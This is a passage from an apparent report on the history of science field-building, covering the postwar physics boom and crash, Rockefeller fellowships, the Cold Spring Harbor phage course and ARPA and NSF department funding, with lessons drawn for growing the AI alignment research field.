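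In the 1930s, reviewers argued with a textbook's interpretation of quantum mechanics but agreed that it should offer one. By the 1950s and 1960s, they were praising authors for leaving philosophy out. A Berkeley physicist who had learned the subject from Schiff's first edition recommended the third edition, partly because the book had left no time for "pseudo-philosophical speculations". Physicists trained during the boom were now deciding how to train the next group, and they approved of the training they had received. Dilution could persist in this way after the crowding ends, although here the standard had changed rather than simply dropped.

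At Stanford, the exams changed as the number of students grew. In the early 1950s, when ten to twelve new graduate students arrived each year, the faculty kept notes on how each one reasoned in the oral exam. As the intake rose toward 30, they stopped taking these notes. Written exams moved from essays to calculations, and the faculty considered true-false questions to save grading time.

The intake peaked at 37 in 1969 and fell to 16 in 1972. That year the department rewrote its exam so that 40% of the problems called for short answers or essays, almost twice the share of the previous decade. It also started an informal seminar on "speculations in physics". The old oral exam notes may have been as valuable as the essays, because they recorded how a student thought. Without such notes, a department knows less about which of its graduates have good judgment.

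### Was class size really the cause?

Kaiser considers several other explanations. The puzzles had not been solved, and researchers outside the United States were still working on them, so a solution can't explain why physicists stopped discussing them. Employers might have wanted people who could calculate, but Kaiser found no correlation between the style of a department's course and where its graduates found jobs.

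The war is a stronger candidate for explaining why teaching became pragmatic, and it may have made many teachers more so, though it evidently did not force them to be. Physicists who had spent years building radar and bombs against a deadline might have brought their impatience back to the classroom. Peter Galison's *Physics between War and Peace* traces the war's effects throughout postwar physics. Kaiser's main counterexample is Lothar Nordheim, who had run the physics division at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory and was about to start full-time work on the hydrogen bomb. In 1950 Nordheim taught a class of a dozen at Duke and spent two lectures on a single experiment that shows how strange quantum theory is.

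Textbooks from other countries fit the class-size explanation. In Britain and the Soviet Union, where enrollments also surged, authors included few discussion problems until enrollments fell. In France, West Germany and Austria, where there was no surge, authors kept writing long chapters about interpretation. But the countries with a surge had also built nuclear weapons during or soon after the war, whereas France did so later and West Germany and Austria never did. The comparison therefore cannot fully separate the effect of crowded classrooms from that of military work.

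The changes after 1970 are harder to explain by the war, since the same physicists were often still teaching. In the 1950s, Feynman told a graduate class that philosophical questions were unnecessary for the progress of physics. By 1976, he was leading open-ended discussions with about a dozen undergraduates. However, campus culture also changed a great deal in those years, which may partly explain the revived interest in big questions. Crowding probably pushed conceptual questions out of the classroom, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the change it caused.

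### What physics gained and lost

Kaiser denies that the new style was a "dumbing down". The later editions of Schiff's textbook set beginning graduate students problems that leading physicists could not have solved ten or twenty years earlier. Physicists also made great discoveries during and after the boom. In the early 1950s they joked that somebody found a new particle every month, and in the 1970s they completed much of the standard model, the theory of the known particles and forces. Cole and Meyer's citation counts showed no drop for the large cohorts of the 1960s.

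None of this shows that conceptual teaching was useless. Fundamental particle physics offered plenty of problems on which physicists could make progress by calculating, and a field with such problems can do well for decades without asking many other questions. The neglected questions also turned out to matter. According to Physics Today, Kaiser argued in an earlier book that physicists returned to them when the job market collapsed, and that this led to advances in quantum information science, the study of how to compute and communicate with quantum systems. No one knows whether those advances would have come sooner without the boom.

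Hiring decisions directly discouraged research on such questions. In the early 1950s Berkeley let go of a young theorist, R. H. Good, after a year and a half because Good's work, on difficult points in quantum field theory, did not yield thesis problems. The department chair had no complaint about Good's research or teaching, and thought it was too early to say whether the work would prove important. But Berkeley had more than 200 graduate students, and the chair wanted junior faculty to choose subjects that were "not trivial" but not too hard or slow for a student. Around the same time the chair sped up another physicist's promotion, largely because that person was good at devising thesis topics.

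This example comes from only one department, but it may be the closest parallel to alignment fellowships, which rely more on supervised projects than on lectures. A mentor who takes on several fellows for ten weeks needs problems that each can finish in that time. If programs or employers then favor mentors who can supply many such problems, research that is slow or hard to divide will lose people even if everyone agrees that it matters.

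The graduates could calculate, but employers found other faults with them. In April 1970 Strassenburg, who worked on education and employment at the American Institute of Physics, reported that companies were complaining that new physicists were overspecialized and disdained applied research.

Physicists had become more specialized as the literature grew. In 1928 Berkeley expected its doctoral students to have a good general knowledge of all of physics, but few departments asked for this after the war. *Physics Abstracts*, which summarized new papers from around the world, printed about 4,000 summaries in 1948, 7,500 in 1949 and 84,000 in 1971. The jump in 1949 must partly reflect a backlog or wider coverage, since research cannot have nearly doubled in one year, but the later growth is clear. The number of papers on AI safety has grown even faster since 2022.

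The leading American journal, the *Physical Review*, received 1,379 submissions in 1955, twice as many by 1965 and nearly three times as many by 1968. By Kaiser's count, it published under 5,000 pages in 1951 and more than 30,000 in 1974. Harnwell's figure of nearly 13,000 for 1950 would make the increase much smaller. Either way, no one could read it all, and the editor, Samuel Goudsmit, observed in 1962 that overwhelmed subscribers looked only at the few articles in their own narrow field.

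Physicists argued for twenty years about whether to divide the journal. In a 1955 ballot, most voters favored dividing it, but the society's council refused because its members did not want to split physics into compartments. The editors then divided it in stages. When they let subscribers choose one of two halves in 1965, only 45% kept taking both. In 1970 the journal was split into four, just as submissions stopped growing. The council had kept the papers in one journal but had not found a way to help people read outside their specialty. Any growing science specializes, and the boom mostly made physics specialize faster than physicists could adapt. Specialization harms research taste because someone who reads only one specialty has little basis for judging whether it is still the best place to work.

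Some departments avoided the crowding. In 1955 American universities awarded about 500 physics doctorates, or between six and ten for each department that offered the degree. In 1970 the average was still about ten, because the number of departments had grown almost as fast as the number of doctorates. The worst crowding was in a few large departments. Morse and Koster reported in *Physics Graduate Alumni* (1961) that MIT alone had awarded more than 5% of the country's physics doctorates since 1930.

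Spreading students more evenly would have kept classes smaller, but it would have sent more students to departments with less experience of training researchers. There was also little common check on quality. Physics societies had avoided judging doctoral programs, and in a 1976 editorial Physics Today was still asking whether they should set minimum standards.

### The crash and the failed forecasts

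Physics doctorates peaked in 1971 and had fallen 47% by 1980, while doctorates in all fields fell only 8% from their own peak. Jobs disappeared even faster. The American Institute of Physics ran a placement service that matched physicists with employers:

| Year | Registered job seekers | Jobs on offer | Seekers per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 449 | 514 | 0.9 |
| 1968 | 989 | 253 | 3.9 |
| 1970 | 1,010 | 63 | 16 |
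| 1971 | 1,053 | 53 | 20 |

These figures exaggerate how many physicists were out of work, because people also found jobs in other ways. *A parting look at the National Register* (Barisch, 1971) put unemployment among physicists and astronomers at 2.1% in early 1970, compared with 1.6% for all scientists, and lower for those with doctorates. Newcomers were worse off, with Physics Today reporting in January 1972 that unemployment and underemployment among people who had earned physics degrees in 1970 were almost twice the rates for all sciences. Europhysics News (1971) described a sharp rise in applications from American physicists to European institutes.

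The decline had several causes. Defense Department officials decided that paying for basic research at universities had been a poor investment, while students protested against military money on campus. The government ended the draft exemption for graduate students, which had kept many of them in physics. Better relations with the Soviet Union and a weak economy then led to cuts in defense and education spending. Physics had relied on military money more than most subjects, and it declined more. Alignment research is similarly exposed because it relies on donors whose wealth comes from AI.

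Economists have a standard explanation for booms and busts in scientific jobs, called the cobweb model. It rests on the delay between choosing a subject and graduating in it. Suppose pay for physicists is x percent above its long-run level. If each extra 1% of pay attracts b percent more students, the next cohort will be b·x percent larger than normal. If employers hire e percent more people for each 1% that pay falls, then pay has to drop to (b/e)·x percent below its long-run level before they will hire everyone. In the simplest version, each cohort is the whole supply of workers, and the next gap in pay is therefore

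next gap = −(b/e)·(current gap)

If b/e is 0.8, pay that starts 10% too high is 8% too low when the next cohort graduates, then 6.4% too high for the one after. These swings eventually die out, but they grow if b/e is greater than 1. More elaborate versions of the model have students respond to the pay they expect in the future.

The model explains why a field can swing between shortage and surplus without anyone behaving foolishly, but it has not worked for forecasting. A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed attempts since the 1950s to predict supply and demand for scientists with doctorates and concluded that no model had produced accurate forecasts.

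Kaiser prefers to compare the physics boom to a speculative bubble, in which excitement about rising prices attracts more buyers and pushes prices higher still. In physics the excitement was about a shortage of scientists, and each alarming report brought in more money and students. The bubble comparison fits the Soviet statistics better than the cobweb model does, because Congress was responding to a misread number, not to physicists' pay. But it is no better for forecasting, since people can usually identify a bubble only after it bursts. A change in military and economic policy ended this one, and a study of student numbers would have missed it.

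Official forecasts were poor during both physics booms. A 1964 report predicted a crisis in American physics by 1970. There was one, but Optica's *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts* explains that it was a shortage of jobs, not graduates. From 1986 the National Science Foundation warned that the country would be short of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010, using a projection that ignored demand. Defense spending was rising again, and physics doctorates climbed nearly to their old peak. When the Cold War ended, unemployment among scientists and mathematicians with doctorates reached double digits. By 2002, physics doctorates had fallen 26% from their 1990s peak. Congress held hearings, and the foundation closed the division that had made the projection.

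The first crash also affected who taught physics. Nelson and Vogel (1995) wrote that events around 1970 froze the membership of physics departments. A commenter on Orzel's *One Person's Golden Age Is Another Person's Catastrophic Crash* said that nearly everyone with a permanent job in an American physics department had started it in the 1960s. Stanford could rewrite its examination within two years of the fall in enrollments, but changing the faculty took much longer. Physicists hired under the pressure of the boom therefore went on training students and choosing their colleagues long after enrollments had fallen.

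## Fellowships and short courses that moved scientists into new fields

A field can grow faster by retraining scientists from other fields than by waiting for its own students to finish doctorates. The laser study suggested that retrained scientists may need less time than new graduates before they can train others (a shorter D in the growth equation). American physicists retrained in a similar way in the 1920s, when they learned quantum theory from Europeans. From the 1930s, physicists and chemists moved into biology and helped create molecular biology.

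### American physicists learn quantum theory

In the early 1920s American physicists were excellent experimenters, but very few understood the new theory of atoms, whose main centers were Munich, Göttingen and Copenhagen. The group that invented quantum mechanics around 1925 consisted mostly of about two hundred graduate students and recent doctors, according to the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine's *Knabenphysik*. That is about a third as many people as worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025.

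Datta's *Quantum Mechanics as a Stimulus for American Theoretical Physics* draws heavily on the historian Stanley Coben's 1971 account of how the Americans caught up in quantum mechanics. American theorists were isolated, and German journals reached them at least a month late, which mattered because the theory was changing so fast. Universities also valued professors more for their teaching than for their research.

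In 1919 the Rockefeller Foundation gave the National Research Council $500,000 to spend on physics and chemistry over five years. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *National Research Fellowships in Physics and Chemistry* (1919) reported that the plan was mostly fellowships for people who had already shown "a high order of ability in research". Winners could start on open research problems as soon as they had their doctorates.

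The Council wanted these fellows to work primarily at American institutions, and its undated notice *National Research Fellowships*, which covers most of the natural sciences, has the same condition. Physicists who wanted to work abroad could seek funding from the Guggenheim Foundation or the International Education Board, another Rockefeller charity. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Foundation Contributions to Physics Research* describes the board's "elaborate fellowship and exchange program" within Europe and across the Atlantic.

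The stays could be short. E. U. Condon finished a doctorate at Berkeley in 1926 and spent 1926–27 in Munich and then in Göttingen with Max Born, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. Universities soon hired Condon, who became a lecturer at Columbia in spring 1928, an assistant professor at Princeton that year, and a professor at Minnesota in 1929, according to a biographical entry from the American Philosophical Society. Edwin Kemble went to Göttingen for seven months in 1927, according to the Guggenheim Foundation's *Edwin C. Kemble*. Kemble was already an assistant professor at Harvard and had taught quantum theory there in 1919, before quantum mechanics existed. Seven months was enough for someone with that background to catch up.

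American universities also brought European theorists to the United States. Robert Millikan arranged for at least one leading European theorist to visit Caltech every year, and Born lectured at MIT in 1925–26. Department heads gave permanent posts to more than a dozen accomplished European theorists, some of whom were escaping rigid hierarchies or quotas on Jewish faculty. Samuel Goudsmit and George Uhlenbeck, who had discovered the spin of the electron, went to Michigan. In terms of the growth equation, these visits and hires added mentors beyond those the fellowships were training.

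Because all this happened at once, it is hard to say how much the fellowships contributed. Datta doesn't count the fellows or compare them with physicists who stayed at home. Donors also preferred universities that already looked promising, and those would probably have improved anyway. The case does show that a country can build a new theoretical subject within about a decade if its recruits are already good physicists and the people who know the theory are willing to teach them.

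### Weaver's program in biology

In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation put Warren Weaver, a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin, in charge of its work in the natural sciences. Weaver looked back on the program in the foundation's *Annual Report, 1958* (1958). The budget was about $2 million a year, too little to support every science. In 1933 the foundation decided to concentrate on biology, especially the use of tools from physics and chemistry to study living things. Until then, the Rockefeller charities had given nearly four times as much in field-specific grants to the physical sciences as to biology.

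After the decision, the foundation's officers chose a subject first and then looked for strong people within it. Before, they had mostly looked for leading scientists and institutions, whatever their subject. Weaver traveled often and got to know scientists and their institutions in person. These visits may have predicted later performance better than application forms would have, because a visitor to a laboratory can learn things about a candidate that a form leaves out. But the officers could also have missed good people who were unknown to everyone they met.

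From 1932 to the end of 1958 the program committed $88.3 million, of which $48.9 million went to experimental biology and most of the rest to agriculture. About 1,400 people held its fellowships or scholarships, usually outside their own countries. Weaver called a well-run fellowship program probably "the safest and best money a foundation can spend", but the foundation put only 13.5% of the money into training, or about $8,500 per person, and 62.5% into research grants. Scientists who changed fields therefore had some prospect of a grant after their fellowship ended.

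The figure of 1,400 includes agricultural scientists and people who were already biologists, so the number who changed fields was smaller. Physicists are the best-known recruits, but within experimental biology the foundation spent more on work that combined biology with chemistry (about $10.7 million) than with physics ($3.3 million) or mathematics ($0.5 million).

### How Max Delbrück changed fields

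Max Delbrück was a physicist in Berlin. To teach at a university, he needed a certificate of "political maturity" from a Nazi indoctrination camp, and he twice failed to get one. In 1937 the Rockefeller Foundation offered him a fellowship in biology without waiting for an application. *Early Days at Caltech* (1993), part of a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Delbrück, describes what happened next.

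Delbrück went to Caltech to learn fruit-fly genetics from Thomas Hunt Morgan's group, but the specialists' jargon was too hard to master in a reasonable time, even with help from two of Morgan's colleagues. Then he happened to miss a seminar by Emory Ellis on bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria, and went to ask Ellis about it.

Ellis demonstrated the method on a plate covered with bacteria. A single phage, too small to see, multiplies and kills the bacteria around it, leaving a clear spot called a plaque that anyone can count. To Delbrück this was like doing simple experiments on "something like atoms in biology". They worked together for a year, and in 1939 they published a method for measuring how phages multiply. The method became central to the field.

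The foundation chose its fellow well, but the fellow succeeded only by abandoning the plan for the fellowship. There was time to do this because the funding lasted a year or two and wasn't tied to a fixed project. A fellow with ten weeks and a mentor's project description has much less opportunity to find out that the project is wrong for them.

The foundation renewed the fellowship for another year. By the time it ended, war had made it virtually impossible for Delbrück to return to Berlin, and he took a junior post teaching physics at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. The National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993) recounts that the foundation paid half his salary on condition that half his time was free for biology. This was a cheap way to keep a retrained scientist from being pulled back into his old subject, and no biology department had to risk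 hiring a physicist.

Phage research needed someone who would stay in the field. Macfarlane Burnet and Martin Schlesinger had done highly original work earlier, but Schlesinger died in 1936, Burnet changed fields soon afterwards, and neither left students to continue the work. Ellis also went back to studying tumors. Delbrück then found two partners in Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee already working on phages in New York, and Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St. Louis.

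Luria and Delbrück's 1943 experiment shows what a physicist could add to biology. When phages attack a culture of bacteria, a few bacteria survive and their descendants are resistant. Either contact with the phage made the survivors resistant, or they had mutated before it arrived. Luria proposed growing many separate cultures from a few bacteria each, exposing them all to the phage, and comparing how many bacteria survived in each.

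If contact with the phage causes resistance, each bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, and survivor counts should vary only as much as random sampling allows, with a variance about equal to their mean. But if bacteria mutate while a culture is growing, a mutant that appears ten generations before the phage arrives will have about 1,000 resistant descendants by then, while one that appears at the last moment will have none. Most cultures would then have few survivors, and an occasional one would have a huge number. Luria wrote to Delbrück, who replied two weeks later with a full mathematical theory. The counts varied far more than sampling could explain, which showed that the bacteria had mutated before contact.

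### Three weeks at Cold Spring Harbor

By 1945 very few people knew how to do this kind of work, so Delbrück started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island. The laboratory mailed an outline to people who might be interested (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1945). The course ran full-time for three weeks. Students did experiments on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and met to discuss the results on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. Physics departments were about to drop this kind of discussion-based teaching as their classes grew.

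Applicants faced no formal requirements in biology, but they had to show on a test that they could multiply and divide large numbers and knew some calculus and the properties of exponential functions.

Students needed the arithmetic to count phages. A student diluted a sample until it produced a countable number of plaques, then calculated the original concentration. If a tenth of a milliliter of a ten-million-fold dilution gives 50 plaques, the original contained 5 billion phages per milliliter.

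Students used the exponential functions to control how many phages infect each bacterium. If there are ten bacteria for every phage and the phages attach at random, a fraction e^(−0.1) of the bacteria, or about 90.5%, escape infection. Another 9% get exactly one phage, and only 0.5% get more. About 95% of the infected bacteria therefore contain a single phage, so the student can measure what one phage does.

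In the first session students grew and counted phages, isolated a new one from feces, and selected resistant bacteria that they used in later sessions. By the fifth they were measuring how long a phage takes to multiply inside a bacterium and how many new phages come out. In the last session they infected bacteria with two kinds of phage at once to see how one can shut out the other. Several students then stayed for much of the summer and did small research projects.

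The first class had six students, taught by Delbrück and two assistants. Among the students were a professor of bacteriology, two people from a university chemistry department and a Rockefeller fellow from Iceland. Twelve students came in 1946 and fifteen in 1947. The 1947 class included the physicist Leo Szilard, Aaron Novick of the Argonne National Laboratory and a member of Cornell's physics department (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1947). Szilard and Novick stayed on to cross two phages and obtained new combinations of the phages' traits, but the experiment did not answer their main question.

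The phage course soon stopped depending on its founder, Delbrück, who was the main instructor only for the first three years. Mark Adams of New York University taught alongside him in 1947 and later ran the course. Former students also sent new ones. In an oral history, Lark (2015) recalled being young, with "an education" but no focus, when Szilard suggested the course as one of two ways to spend the summer. Adams accepted Lark within about a week.

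The Cold Spring Harbor phage course ran for 26 years in a row and taught more than 400 people, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993). Its classes stayed small, averaging about 13 students in the first ten years and 17 after that. Of the roughly 130 students in the first ten courses, at least 30 (23%) became recognized phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. That is a high share for a three-week course, but many of them would presumably have entered the field without it, since people who spend part of a summer studying phages are already interested. The memoir says only that the course must have confirmed their interest.

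Alignment programs report that about four in five of their alumni stay in the field, a much higher share than for the phage course. But the phage figure counts students who became recognized researchers, which is harder than having a job in the field, and many of the students already had careers elsewhere. A microbiologist who learned to count phages could still have used the technique after returning to their earlier work.

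### Why a shared organism helped, and what it cost

Until 1944, most phage researchers used viruses and bacteria that they had isolated themselves. If two laboratories got different results, nobody could tell whether one had made a mistake or they were studying different organisms. Delbrück persuaded the others to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, that all infect the same strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, an agreement known as the "phage treaty".

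The treaty made teaching much easier. Instructors needed only one set of materials and already knew roughly what each experiment should show, so they could find beginners' mistakes quickly. Students who went home with the same strains could compare their results with everyone else's. Phages also gave fast feedback, since one particle produces about 200 more in half an hour. Instructors still had to teach techniques by hand, but students no longer had to learn a different version of them in each laboratory. Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, adds that published manuals with detailed protocols spread the methods further.

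The disadvantage of concentrating on standard phages was clear from the start. A researcher at Cold Spring Harbor in the summer of 1945 pointed out that viruses which grow badly under standard conditions "are likely to be thrown out at an early stage", and deliberately tried to work with a difficult one. The virus formed plaques only if the plates had enough broth and salt. It did not clear a liquid culture in ordinary broth, the usual sign that a phage has killed the bacteria, and the researcher could make stocks only by washing phages off the plates. After a summer's work, the researcher could report little about the virus except that it did not seem closely related to any of the seven standard phages. Someone who wanted quick results would have been sensible to avoid it, but if everyone had done so, the field would have learned little about viruses of its kind.

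Alignment researchers could get similar benefits by teaching newcomers on an agreed set of open models and experiments, but they would run the same risk of overlooking behavior that those models don't show.

One protection is to keep changing what the course teaches. By 1947, Adams and Delbrück had added new experiments to keep up with research. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Annual Report 1968*, its new director, James Watson, openly asked whether the summer courses were still worth running. He kept the phage course but expanded a single course on animal cells and viruses into three, because important problems in that area looked ready to be solved. Johnston's *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course* explains that the phage course became one on advanced bacterial genetics in the mid-1970s, after biologists had learned to clone genes.

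Watson believed that students got more than techniques from these summers, and that they "often learned what was important to do" and then went home and did it. If so, they were learning research taste, which short programs have the most trouble teaching. Watson was not a neutral observer, since he had been going to Cold Spring Harbor for twenty years and was writing partly to attract donors. But he may be right, and a plausible reason is that nearly everyone lived on the site, so beginners could talk to leading scientists over breakfast as well as in class.

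As the number of courses grew, students filled the laboratory's housing, leaving less and less room for the summer researchers and visitors who came to work and talk. These included some of the people the students had come to meet. To make room, Watson tried to raise money for a residence for 32 more people.

### How much did the money cause?

Historians disagree about Weaver's influence. Robert Kohler describes Weaver as an active manager of science who worked in partnership with researchers. Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that people had exaggerated the foundation's part in creating molecular biology. In Abir-Am's view, its officers mostly helped transfer instruments and techniques from physics, and passed over some of the more original ideas. Lily Kay thought the foundation had a great deal of influence but was more critical of its aims, arguing that its leaders wanted a science that could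 help control human behavior and that their money steered biology toward molecules at the expense of other approaches.

Weaver wrote that each research grant is "an experiment without a control", because nobody can know what would have happened without it. The foundation usually paid only part of a project's costs, and Weaver considered it foolish even to try to measure the results. Many of the fellows later won Nobel Prizes or other honors, but Weaver thought this meant little by itself. A funder who picked people already likely to succeed would have a similar list.

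Delbrück's case is stronger evidence than the list of prizes. The fellowship got him out of Germany, and the half salary paid for time in biology at a university that employed him to teach physics. Without that money he might well have remained a physicist. But the foundation had sent him to study flies, so it deserves credit for supporting him and freeing his time, and much less for his choice of phages.

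Weaver also lends some support to Kay's concern about steering. He admitted that he had no experience of biological research and was "almost surely" too enthusiastic about the parts of biology that are easy to measure. He found it hard to get excited about classifying species, for example. Scientists who retrain bring the tastes of their old field along with its skills, and the effect is larger if their funder comes from that field too.

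### The efforts that nobody celebrates

People study the phage course because molecular biology succeeded. Suppose funders had tried the same approach in twenty fields and it had worked in three. Historians would write about those three and find in each a generous foundation, a gifted leader and a summer course. These would look like the causes of success even if the other seventeen fields had had them too.

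Failures are harder to find, but Weaver admitted to one. Between 1932 and 1940 the foundation made several modest grants in meteorology, which was weak in the United States and had obvious military uses. Weaver later called them "a much less successful venture", because the trustees could not be persuaded to make meteorology even a minor regular program. Applied mathematics was also weak, but the foundation supported groups at Brown and New York University for several years, and Weaver thought this had helped. These were grants to build up research, not retraining fellowships, and Weaver was judging his own decisions. Still, the contrast suggests that a few small grants may do little for a field without a longer commitment.

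Delbrück's later work offers a closer comparison. In the early 1950s he became interested in how living things sense their surroundings, and chose to study *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose stalks bend toward light. From 1965 he organized eight workshops on it over twelve years at Cold Spring Harbor. According to the National Academies Press' *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, each lasted about two months and together they attracted more than 100 people. That is about 13 per workshop, the same as in the early phage courses.

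The *Phycomyces* workshops had the same leader and site as the phage course, focused on a single organism, and spent almost three times as long with each group. A community of *Phycomyces* researchers formed around them, but nothing on the scale of molecular biology came of it, and few people outside the field now remember the workshops. The fungus may have been a harder subject or a less fortunate choice, and either way good training could not make up for the difference.

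## Building university departments: three funding strategies compared

Fellowships and summer courses can bring scientists into a new field, but the field still depends on other subjects to educate them first. To produce its own graduates, the field needs professors who can admit doctoral students and supervise them for years, and universities usually group professors into departments.

Three American funders took different approaches to building university departments. From 1962 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) put large sums into computer science at a few universities. From 1965 the National Science Foundation (NSF) tried to improve universities just below the top rank. The Whitaker Foundation, a private charity, built up biomedical engineering and closed in 2006, as planned.

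### ARPA and computer science

When ARPA opened its computing office in 1962, hardly any university had a computer science department. The office's first head was J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people to use computers interactively and for more than calculation. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) puts the office's budget at $9 million in 1962, $15 million in 1965 and $23 million in 1970. If the budget rose steadily between those years, the nine-year total was close to $150 million, though not all of it went to universities.

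The biggest university grant described there was $25 million to MIT for Project MAC between 1963 and 1970, or roughly $240 million in today's money. Licklider chose MIT because it already had people working on artificial intelligence, computer-aided design and programming languages. The researchers first used MIT's existing time-sharing system, in which one computer switches between many users so fast that each seems to have it to themselves. They then built a larger system with General Electric and Bell Laboratories. It was finished in 1969 and eventually served up to 300 users at a time.

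The ARPA office didn't use outside reviewers. A program manager with a good idea had to convince only two people, the head of the office and the head of ARPA. Managers were usually academics on a two-year tour who knew the field's researchers personally. The Office of Naval Research also scouted for talent by giving people small contracts, and ARPA then funded the promising projects on a larger scale. This probably predicted success better than reading proposals, because ARPA could see how people did research before committing much money to them.

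ARPA's grants suited doctoral students. The grants ran for several years, so a student could count on being paid until the end of the degree. The office mostly funded teams, and it brought them together every year to present and argue about their results. It also held conferences for graduate students only. A student in an ARPA group could therefore get to know many of the field's leading researchers, including those at other universities.

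Stanford and Carnegie Mellon founded computer science departments in 1965, and MIT did so in 1968. In the United States and Canada, the number of departments awarding doctorates in computing rose from 6 in 1965 to 56 in 1975 and 148 in 1995, according to the National Research Council. American universities awarded 19 computer science doctorates in 1966 and over 900 in 1995. The number of departments grew by an average of 25% a year from 1965 to 1975, about as fast as the technical AI safety workforce has been growing.

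ARPA can take credit for only part of this, because most of the new departments were at universities outside the small group it funded. NSF spent $66 million on campus computing centers between 1958 and 1970, and another $12.3 million from 1968 to 1970 on training, curricula and computer-assisted teaching. Hiring by the computer industry also drew students to the subject, regardless of what the government did.

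ARPA did little to help its graduates continue their research at other universities, a serious weakness in a program meant to build a field. Many of them took ARPA's tools and methods elsewhere. Alan Kay, for example, wrote a doctoral thesis at the University of Utah, with ARPA support, about a computer cheap enough for one person to own. Robert Taylor, who had run ARPA's computing office, then recruited Kay to Xerox, where his ideas helped shape an early personal computer. That was good for computing, but it meant Kay was not at a university supervising doctoral students. In the growth equation, graduates like Kay add little to c, the number of future mentors each mentor trains.

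The range of ideas was narrow too. Each head of the office could choose a successor, and Taylor recalled having "heartily subscribed to the Licklider vision of interactive computing". Within two years of opening, the office was giving more money to computer science research than all other federal agencies combined. Researchers who disagreed with Licklider about where computing should go could still apply to NSF or the Navy, but for much smaller sums. Some also worried that military needs were setting the field's agenda.

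ARPA's funding continued in the 1970s, but the terms changed. In 1969 Congress barred the military from funding research without a direct military purpose. The law was short-lived, but ARPA's managers came under pressure to fund work with quick applications. Licklider found the office changed when he returned to run it in 1974, and in 1975 Defense Department funding for mathematics and computer science hit a two-decade low.

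The departments survived, partly because NSF took over much of the basic research. But the number of computer science doctorates leveled off between 1976 and 1982. NSF worried that departments were producing too few doctorates, partly because they could not afford large experiments, so it started a program in 1981. The program spent $54 million in five years, mostly on equipment, and also helped departments recruit and keep faculty. Universities had evidently found it easier to open departments than to equip them. Alignment departments could have the same trouble, since experiments on large models are expensive.

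The National Research Council thought ARPA was right about whom to fund, and credited it with more influence on computing in the 1960s than any other government agency. However, the council's account of how the office worked relies heavily on interviews with people who ran it, and most of its case studies are of technologies that succeeded. The council itself considered the benefits of federal research funding "difficult, if not impossible" to quantify. The growth figures describe the whole field, so we can't tell from them how much better the ARPA departments did than they would have with less money.

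### The Science Development program

NSF, by contrast, worried that federal research money was too concentrated. In 1964 the top 20 universities received 47% of it, and a presidential committee had already called for more first-rate graduate centers. NSF therefore started the Science Development program, which excluded universities that were already outstanding. According to its 1964 annual report, NSF would pick those with the most potential to reach a higher level of quality and stay there. Physics Today's *NSF Science Development grants* (1965) quoted the aim as helping "already good institutions" to move forward quickly. This is a harder judgment than ARPA's, because a funder can more easily tell who is good now than who is about to improve.

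GAO, which audits the government for Congress, described three kinds of grant. The largest went to 31 universities, which received about $177 million between 1965 and 1972, most in grants of $3 million to $7 million. These grants lasted three years, and many universities got two more years of funding. Another 11 universities had applied for these grants but were not strong enough across the sciences, so NSF gave them $11.9 million for one or two departments each. From 1967, 62 institutions received departmental grants worth more than $40 million in all. In total, the program spent roughly $230 million at just over 100 institutions. MIT's $25 million for one computing project was more than three times the $7 million at the top of the usual range for a whole university.

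Universities with the largest grants could hire permanent and visiting professors, put up buildings, buy equipment, and pay for students and research. For a later report, GAO visited five universities that had a reputation for having improved. It found that two had used the grant money to hire strong junior and senior faculty, while one had used state money instead. All five had made an explicit commitment to improve, backed by more money and changes in staff. GAO did not visit universities that had hired new professors and stayed mediocre, so its visits can't show how often this approach works.

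David Drew's 1975 evaluation for the National Board on Graduate Education is better evidence because it compared funded departments with unfunded ones. It considered the size of the faculty, where professors moved, how much they published, and the number and quality of graduate students. According to GAO's summary, the grants improved the universities' research capacity. The quality of first-year students in the funded departments improved, but receiving a grant was not closely linked to enrolling more graduate students, and the gains in doctorates were small.

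That is a mixed result for anyone trying to enlarge a field. If a department attracts better students without increasing enrollment, some of those students would probably have studied the same subject elsewhere. Hiring a well-known professor from another university also doesn't add a mentor to the field. The grants may have improved the funded departments partly at the expense of others. Even the measured improvement may overstate the program's effect, because NSF chose universities that it expected to improve anyway.

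The small effect on doctorates may also reflect timing. A student who started in the first year of a three-year grant would usually still have been working on a thesis when the grant ended, and a professor hired in the second year would have had even less time to supervise a student to completion.

NSF did better at spreading money around. The top 20 universities' share of federal research funds fell from 47% in 1964 to 40% in 1974. The share going to the 20 universities that led in 1964 fell further, to 38%, though more than a quarter of that decline came from MIT's Draper Laboratory becoming a separate organization. Drew also found that spreading money geographically conflicted with developing promising universities, because many of them were in regions that already had outstanding ones.

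The University of California, San Diego, rose further than almost any other university in those ten years, from 37th to 5th in federal research funding. It had grown up around the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, a laboratory founded in 1903, and taught only graduate students until 1964. Universities more often start by hiring people to teach undergraduates and hope that research will follow. GAO visited San Diego and three other fast-rising universities, where administrators and researchers credited several factors, including federal development programs, endowed chairs, local support, and the recruitment of outstanding researchers who could attract funds. Research funding is an imperfect measure of quality, especially at a university with a new medical school.

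The Defense Department also tried spreading money across many universities. From 1967, its Project THEMIS made 118 awards worth $88 million to 78 universities, four-fifths of which ranked 50th or lower in federal research funding. Congress thought developing universities was NSF's job, so the department made no new awards after 1969. It stopped funding existing projects in 1971, after four years, which is barely enough time for one group of doctoral students to finish.

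NSF ended the Science Development program in 1972, saying that it had largely met its aims and that the country had enough good doctoral universities in nearly every subject. By then the job market for physicists had collapsed, so arguing for more would have been hard.

### The Whitaker Foundation

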